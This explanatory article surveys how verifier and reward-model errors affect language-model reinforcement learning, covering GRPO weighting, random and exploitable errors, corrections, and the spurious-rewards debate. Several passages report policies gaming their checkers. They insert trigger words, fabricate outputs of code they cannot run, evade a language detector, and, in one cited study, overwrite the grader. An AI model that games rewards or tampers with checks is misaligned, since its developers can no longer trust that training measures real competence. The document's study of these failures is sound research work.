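Vendors disagree about whether experts are scarce. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said demand was three to four times what the company could supply, according to Dagens PS. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Both can be right if few applicants are good enough, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2%.

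Checking a task also takes expert time. Another founder said that making a grader hard to cheat takes many rounds of testing. If the policy never solves a task, a second person may have to solve it without help to show that it is possible. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 an hour for coding work. At that rate, $200 pays for just over three hours and $2,000 for about 33, before the vendor takes any margin. Three hours is very little time to write a task, its tests and a reference solution, let alone have someone else check them.

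Vendors also have to make sure that people did the work. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some using AI to critique AI responses, a spokeswoman said in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. When contractors do this, a buyer could pay $10 for a label that an AI model would have produced for less than a cent. Tight time limits may make contractors more tempted to use AI.

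As models improve, experts take longer to produce usable problems, because fewer of the ones they write are hard enough to sell. Dagens PS describes a mathematician working for Surge AI who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, only to see the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

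## How wrong rewards affect training

A single false positive changes the weight of every rollout in its group. When 2 of 8 attempts at the median prompt are correct and the tests judge all eight correctly, GRPO gives each correct program a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the tests also accept one wrong program, the rewards become three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so each accepted program gets a weight of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29. Training then reinforces the wrong program as strongly as the two correct ones, whose weights are about a quarter lower than before.

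A false negative does less damage in this group. If the tests reject one of the two correct programs, its weight becomes −0.38, but the other correct program's weight rises to +2.65, so the policy still moves towards a correct program.

In a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that the effect of wrong rewards over thousands of groups depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. In the studies they reviewed, random errors mostly slow learning. Fixed errors that the policy cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or hardly at all, while exploitable errors can halt progress or make accuracy collapse.

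### Random errors

Suppose a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether a response is correct, and not on anything else about it. Let r* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let r be the reward the verifier gives. A correct response earns 1 − FNR on average, where FNR is the false negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate, FPR. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\text{FPR}+J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

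The first term is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J, known as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a coin toss. Of the checkers that Gupta and Joshi compare on MATH-500, the rule-based one has a J of about 0.90 and the model-based one has a J of about 0.50.

*Rate or Fate?* derives what this does to a policy over time. If p is the share of responses to a prompt that are wrong, GRPO changes it at the rate

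$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is above 0, wrong responses become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is below 0, wrong responses take over.

In the first case, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. The paper estimates that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with perfect rewards. Values close to 0 occur in real datasets. J lies between −0.1 and 0.1 on the more than 4,000 CodeContests problems whose original tests rejected nearly every program, correct or not.

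Two verifiers with the same J can have different effects because the formula also includes σ. Suppose a policy solves a task in 2% of rollouts and J is 0.8. In large groups, if all the errors are false negatives, the gap between the average weights of correct and wrong rollouts is 89% of what it would be with a perfect verifier. If all the errors are false positives, it is 27%, because the many rewarded wrong rollouts increase σ. On a task that the policy solves 98% of the time, the two figures swap.

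The team tested the theory by adding artificial errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards and, at a J of 0.3, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The difference between the last two scores fits the calculation for hard tasks.

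These scores also show why slower learning can produce a worse model in practice, since a developer with a fixed budget stops before the noisy run catches up. More training may not close the gap if the recipe includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward and the penalty then balance at a point that depends on J, so a noisier verifier leaves the policy with more wrong responses even in the long run.

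The assumption that errors are independent of the response is also doubtful. A rule-based checker that rejects a particular answer once will reject it every time, and Xin notes that verifier errors in practice are systematic rather than random. Error rates can also vary with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without access to reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

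Some policies nevertheless learn from very noisy rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and correct ones did not. J averaged 0.2 over all the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. It learned nothing when rewards were reversed on half of the questions, consistent with the formula.

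Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. It collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4, for which the formula predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will improve.

### Fixed errors the policy cannot exploit

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the policy writes it. Unlike random errors, these false positives don't average out over repeated attempts. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how these false positives affect training, after preregistering the main questions and success criteria.

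The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems. MBPP originally had about three tests per task, and the MBPP+ extension adds about 105. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests and another with only the added ones. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training tasks, the random seeds and the 400 steps of GRPO with groups of 8. Zhang did five runs per test suite on each of three small models: Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B.

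For the Qwen model, the average training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. The extra reward did not reflect better programming. On 292 tasks kept out of training, all scored with the larger suites, the models trained with the added tests scored 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. The gap was also within that margin for the other two models.

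Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded Qwen programs that had passed the original tests but failed the added ones. Of these, 47.57% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty added tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share of wrong programs was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for Llama. This part of the study was exploratory, and the Qwen figure was 68.84% before Zhang revised the rules for classifying failures.

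Zhang predicted which tasks would leak reward by drawing 16 programs per task from each model before training and calculating, among those that passed the original tests, the share that failed the added ones. For Qwen, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded in training. On the tasks flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the clean ones. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false positives, so a developer could get much of the benefit without rewriting every suite.

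The policy kept receiving these rewards but did not learn to get more of them. False positives made up 14.5% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The share probably stayed nearly flat because a bug that passes one task's tests seldom helps on another task, whereas the skills needed to write correct programs carry over. GRPO also gives a correct program and a false positive in the same group the same positive weight, so it does not favor the false positive.

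In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so these groups pushed training in the wrong direction. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen models trained with the original suites finished 1.60 points behind, which could reflect damage that doesn't show up in the overall average. However, the difference was reversed for the DeepSeek model and depended heavily on a few tasks.

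Wrong rewards had little learning to disrupt in this experiment, because with either suite the Qwen model gained only 2 to 3 points on held-out MBPP tasks and less than 2 on HumanEval+, also held out. Zhang repeated the training for 800 steps with the other two models and again found no growth in false positives, though the Llama test could easily have missed a modest increase. Larger models or longer tasks might give different results. Zhang, the only author, discloses that language models ran the code and drafted the text, while Zhang made the rulings on individual tasks.

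### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

An error becomes exploitable when the same habit earns undeserved rewards across many prompts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by adding errors to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which got about 20% of answers right at the start and about 90% after training with error-free rewards. Because they knew every correct answer, they could track true accuracy alongside the reward.

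| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Mostly slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Refuses correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning |
| Refuses correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Rewards answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Rewards close answers on one side only | Worse than rewarding both sides |
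| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | Collapse |

The policy could learn to avoid the false negatives. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. The false negative rate was close to 100% at first, so J was close to 0, but accuracy still improved once the policy found a form that the checker accepted. A policy can't avoid the false negatives if the checker rejects every answer in a subject, so it learns nothing from training on that subject.

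When the checker gave false positives, the policy learned to trigger them. When the checker rewarded close answers, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every rollout then received the same reward, so the advantages were close to 0 and progress stopped. J started well above 0 and fell to about 0 because of what the policy had learned.

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% when the trigger word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The policy that learned to write "Certainly" put it before its usual reasoning, which was mostly correct. The one that learned to write "python" produced code it could not run and then made up the output.

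Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A*ᵢ is the advantage response i would get with a perfect verifier. In the group with 2 correct programs out of 8, suppose the trigger is a phrase that appears in one correct program and two wrong ones. Its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3, or about +0.19. If the phrase appears only in wrong programs, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

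The team repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out before the policy could exploit them, while those with a positive one could spread along with correct reasoning. A developer would therefore need to know how often the starting model uses a trigger and what else the model tends to do when it uses that trigger.

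A checker with a lower overall error rate can still produce a worse policy. When the checker rewarded close answers on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer errors at the start of training than when it rewarded them on both sides, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that errors on both sides leave the policy's guesses centred on the correct value, while one-sided errors push it to overestimate or underestimate.

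Similar failures occur when a judge model's weaknesses are unintentional. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same short opening phrase because the judge accepted it. With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. In both cases, the policies found the weaknesses without an outside attacker, by sampling responses and receiving rewards for them.

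Not every weakness leads to collapse. When researchers gave rubric judges eight artificial biases, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit. A policy may also be too weak to produce the outputs that trigger a weakness, so a verifier that seems safe could fail when a stronger model trains on the same data.

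Earlier training can make a weakness in the grader easier to find. In a test environment where models could overwrite the grader, two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stopped improving. In another condition, six models first imitated solutions, only 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Keeping only the solutions that really solved the task removed the inherited cheating.

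### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Two papers from 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, studies random reversals of coding rewards. *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, studies answer keys that contain a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two by distinguishing between these kinds of error. Random reversals push the policy in no consistent direction, whereas each wrong key repeatedly rewards a mistake the policy already tends to make.

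This explains part of the disagreement, but the measured losses overlap. In the first paper, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In the second, wrong keys lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. These losses are only roughly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but they give little sign that wrong keys do more harm than random reversals at similar error rates.

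The training setup also affects how much harm wrong rewards do. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with random reward errors, a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, in which scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Those runs omitted a standard limit on how far each update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring the limit raised the score with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so part of the damage came from the training setup rather than the rewards.

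Plesner and colleagues also have evidence that a verifier can be too weak. The policy's best reward levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. In a passage Zhang quotes, they acknowledge that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases". The claim in their title therefore holds for moderate random noise in the settings they tested, but does not extend to every verifier with a similar error rate.

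The kind of reward error predicts whether training will slow, stall or collapse better than it predicts the drop in score. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several important results come from a single run, or from one policy paired with one judge.

### Correcting for known error rates

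If a developer knows how often a verifier errs, it is possible to adjust the update. Cai and colleagues, whose method estimates false negatives by rechecking a sample of rejected answers, propose two corrections. The backward correction solves the expected-reward formula for the true reward:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\text{FPR}}{1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}}$$

Suppose the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20%, so J is 0.7. An accepted response gets a corrected reward of 0.9 / 0.7, about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7, about −0.14. The average corrected reward is then exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The correction does not make individual verdicts more accurate, so a wrong response that the verifier accepted still gets 1.29.

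Dividing by J makes the updates erratic when the verifier is poor. If both error rates are 45%, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. These rewards are still right on average, but a single mistaken verdict has a large effect on the update.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. It gives each accepted response a weight equal to that rate and each rejected response a weight equal to the rate minus 1. In the example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is then 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones. The policy still improves, because making wrong responses less likely leaves more probability for correct ones.

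GRPO can cancel a correction applied before it normalizes the rewards. The backward correction multiplies every reward by the same number and adds the same constant, and GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In the group with three accepted programs and five rejected ones, the weights are +1.29 and −0.77 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as the weights.

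Even then, a correction may add little if the errors are random and their rates are the same for every prompt. Subtracting the mean reward already leaves an update that points in the right direction on average but is J times the correct size. Dividing by J restores the correct size, but a developer could do the same by raising the learning rate. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

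The reported gains vary widely. When artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format, the model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over training with a rule-based checker. Another team gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models, but needed labelled examples to estimate the models' error rates. Both sets of results come from Gupta and Joshi, who also note that the forward correction failed on the wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's study, even with the true error rates.

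According to the survey, nobody has tested these corrections against a false positive that the policy can exploit. They would probably do badly, because the error rate changes as the policy learns. A correction based on an initial false positive rate of 5% would be far off once the rate reached 90%. Re-estimating the rate during training would not solve the problem once the rate neared 100%, because acceptance would then be almost no evidence that a response is correct.

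Using a trusted verifier for some of the training steps works better against these errors. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier once every 10 steps meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every second step. The policies usually kept the habit that triggered the false positives but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Many real tasks have no perfect verifier, so a developer would have to rely on experts or a stronger judge for a tenth to a half of all training steps.

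### Errors in reward models

Errors in human or AI preference labels reach the policy through a reward model. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, J is 1 − 2e, and as long as e is below one half, the reward model learns a smaller gap between the two responses but still favors the same one. On a pair where 90% of careful judges would prefer the same response, flipping a quarter of the labels cuts the Bradley–Terry score difference from about 2.2 to about 0.85.

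Errors concentrated in one kind of response are more dangerous. Pan and colleagues let the error probability ρ(x) depend on the item x, and show that the expected training loss is

$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{true}}+\rho(x)\,L_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two losses compare the reward model's prediction with the true label and with a wrong one. If ρ(x) is 5% everywhere, the true labels dominate. If it exceeds one half for some recognisable group of two-way choices, the reward model does best by learning the wrong answer for that group.

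The AI judge in the earlier voting example picked the longer response in 90% of the pairs where the longer response was worse. A reward model that can recognise those pairs learns to score the padded response about 2.2 points higher than the better one. Such pairs made up only 15% of the data, so the reward model will look accurate overall if the other labels are mostly right. But a policy can write padded responses to almost any prompt, so the error may affect far more than 15% of its output.

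Automatic estimates of label noise may miss a consistent preference for longer responses. Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to estimate the noise in HH-RLHF and also ran it on two other datasets. It flagged only 6.09% of UltraFeedback and 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and AI models. If Cleanlab's classifier learned from the same labels, it may have learned their bias too, and the preference for length would then look correct.

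Optimising against a reward model can magnify even small errors. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Among responses that score 2, the average true quality is then only 1, and the other point is error. Training for high scores therefore favours overestimated responses as well as good ones, so scores rise faster than quality.

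In this simple case, quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than the ones they replace, which might happen if the reward model gives padded responses higher scores. Overoptimisation occurs when training beyond some point raises the score but makes the responses worse. Gupta and Joshi trace this result for learned rewards to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

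A KL penalty limits how far the policy can follow a mistaken score. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model. When the reward model gives a padded response a lead of 2.2 points, the odds of that response over the better one rise about ninefold if β is 1, and about 81-fold if β is 0.5. The penalty restrains genuine improvements by the same factor, so a stronger one protects against the reward model's mistakes at the price of learning less from its correct judgements.

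Cleaner labels alone do not prevent overoptimisation, because the policy eventually produces responses unlike any in the preference data. For example, Gupta and Joshi report that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% when its reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps. In another study, also using such a model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's responses, which suggests that much of the reward had gone to wording rather than reasoning.

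A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses does not reliably predict how well it will train a policy. One reward model withstood direct attempts to fool it but still failed in reinforcement learning. A judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, but trained better policies.

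## Why random and incorrect rewards appeared to work

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding one model by coin flip raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The theory of random errors predicts that a policy rewarded this way will drift without improving. If this result held generally, developers could save most of what they spend on answer keys.

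The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO on questions from DeepScaleR. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The same, using only questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
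| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Randomly rewarding only one rollout in 1,000 also worked eventually. However, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, coin-flip rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

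### Code that the model cannot run

Before training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the expected output itself. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for answers with code and for those without, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, explaining roughly half of the observed gain. The rest must come from better answers within each style. For example, Shao and colleagues noticed that answers became less repetitive.

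Experiments tested the role of code. Making the Qwen model open every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding boxed answers stopped helping the Qwen model when answers containing Python received no reward. But rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code cannot be the only useful habit.

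### How a coin flip can favour a habit

Rewards assigned by coin flip go to good and bad answers equally often, so both have an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the useful part of the signal to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can move the policy between one batch of rollouts and the next.

Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, only negative advantages still affect it, pushing it down. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only positive advantages do, pushing it up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%, which could never reach the upper limit of 102%, so clipping can limit its fall but not its rise. A token at 50% reaches the limit at 60%. Over many updates, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to write.

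When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, rewards assigned by coin flip gave no reliable improvement in 650 training steps, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### A low starting score

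The gains also depend on the model's score before training, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B varies greatly with the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as training with coin-flip rewards did.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's pretrained models. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and make a similar criticism.

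The same problem probably affects Lv and colleagues' experiment with reversed rewards, in which Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% before training, so more than half of the rise may have been ability that the 4.82% baseline failed to capture.

A low starting score leaves room for improvement, but it does not explain why random rewards would produce it. Researchers have proposed that training brings back memorised answers, makes the policy more confident, or makes better use of skills the model already has.

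### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each question and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows the percentage of questions completed exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
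| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining data included many of the older questions.

To see whether random rewards help on unfamiliar questions, the team generated arithmetic problems from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained the Qwen model on 700 problems and tested it on 300, using problems with 5 steps in one experiment and 10 in another. Many answers were long decimals that the model rarely matched exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers:

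$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew longer. Rewarding wrong answers instead of correct ones made performance collapse.

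Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. They suggest that clipping favours memorised answers because the model already gives their tokens a high probability. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being unfamiliar to the model. If they give the model less opportunity to use a habit such as writing code, random rewards could fail on them for that reason, even if memorisation plays no part.

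Shao and colleagues also note that the Qwen model stays accurate when the numbers in familiar questions change, so some of its behaviour goes beyond recalling exact answers. Their co-author Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that Qwen may have trained on near copies of test questions with different numbers. Such training would still inflate the benchmark score, but the model would have learned how to solve those types of question.

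*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have found the network layers through which spurious rewards activate memorised answers. However, it treats every question the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked. That assumes much of what the study needs to prove, because a model can start answering a question correctly for other reasons.

### Clipping and confidence

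In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged both the clipping and the contamination explanations. They derived an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and concluded that it is too weak to be a useful learning signal. In their view, clipping mainly reduces entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. An earlier approximation for the change in entropy H after one update is

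$$H(\pi_{\text{new}})-H(\pi_{\text{old}})\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),A(x,y)\big)$$

where A is the advantage. Coin flips do not depend on how probable a response is, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay the same. Chen and colleagues observed that it fell, and attribute the difference mainly to clipping, which the approximation leaves out.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper clipping limit makes the policy more confident and the lower one makes it less confident. Two teams training with random rewards could therefore get different results just by setting these limits differently.

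Chen and colleagues also found that greater confidence does not necessarily improve accuracy. A policy that converges on its most common answer does better only if that answer is usually right. They propose that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because these models write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. This would account for the lack of harm to strong models better than it would account for their improvement. Shao and colleagues point out that if most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised ones are too.

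Chen and colleagues also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, and argue that contamination therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Clean training questions would not rule out contamination, because the leak that Wu and colleagues found involves test questions, and Chen and colleagues also tested mainly on MATH-500. The gains in Llama are better evidence, since Llama-3.1-8B could complete few of the truncated questions. But Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

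*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards improved a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never wrote code for these puzzles before or after training, so writing code cannot explain its gains.

### Latent ability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to study what a model can almost do. They trained two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, one from the end of pretraining and one from after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage with more high-quality and task-focused data.

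Each version generated a set of rollouts, and the team assigned them random rewards. Both versions then trained on both sets, with 16 runs per combination. Because the two versions trained on identical rollouts and rewards, any difference between their results had to come from the models.

| Rollouts written by | Model trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
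| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version started at 13.5% with either set of rollouts and gained more on average than the earlier version from both, so the accuracy of the rollouts cannot be the whole explanation. However, the gains varied widely between runs. With the earlier version's rollouts, nearly all of the later version's average gain came from the run that reached 80.0%, and the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. With its own rollouts, the later version still gained about 11.7 points on average when its best run is excluded.

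In another experiment, the team replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A version of the model from later in mid-training started at 20.5%, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no answers, so it probably helped by prompting the model to write the kind of reasoning that random updates could strengthen.

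Mao and colleagues define a model's reachability as the highest average score that any allowed training procedure can achieve within a fixed budget. Many of their headline results are the best of several runs rather than averages, and picking the best run requires the correct answers, which the rewards did not use. This selection cannot explain the whole effect, however, because no run without the instruction came close to 68.5%.

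Because the problems were new, these results weaken the claim that random rewards only help models recall memorised test answers. They do not show how much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500 came from memory. Mid-training may also have included similar problems, which would have made the skill familiar to the model even though the questions were new.

### When the wrong labels are really wrong

A simpler partial explanation for the gain from incorrect labels is that many of them were correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues used and found that 8 were right. Some questions had several valid answers but only one in the key. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

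Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each question. They removed every label that either a rule-based checker or a GPT-5 judge matched to one of these answers. GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as valid, but removing the labels that matched them only made the dataset smaller. In total, they removed 16.4% of the labels and kept 12,769 questions. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100.

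The first sample is still a reason for some caution. If only 16.4% of the original labels had been correct, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct ones about 1% of the time. Some correct labels may have remained after filtering, in which case wrong labels probably do more harm than the study found.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong labels, and it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the same model trained on clean labels. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It did better than the starting model when each had one attempt per question, but worse when each had several. Training on its own mistakes had apparently made some answers more likely without increasing the number of questions it could solve.

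Replacing the answer keys with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 did much more damage, leaving scores 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's. Random keys differ from coin-flip rewards because a rollout rarely matches its key, so most groups earn no reward and give the policy no learning signal. When a rollout does match, it is almost certainly wrong, and GRPO reinforces it strongly. The study did not test coin-flip rewards, so it does not refute that part of *Spurious Rewards*.

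The team also tried five changes to the algorithm on data with 50% wrong labels: Dr. GRPO, DAPO, the forward correction by Cai and colleagues, TIS, and SAPO. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

Real annotation errors reduced performance by a similar amount. In a Text2SQL task, a model translates a question into a database query and receives the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference query. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 training items from BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL dataset. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 items, or 62%.

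They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected items. On a corrected test set, the models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. These results matter because they extend beyond mathematics and small Qwen models. However, an error rate of 62% is very high, and the drop in scores could be much smaller for a dataset with a few wrong references.

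### Control runs for a dataset claim

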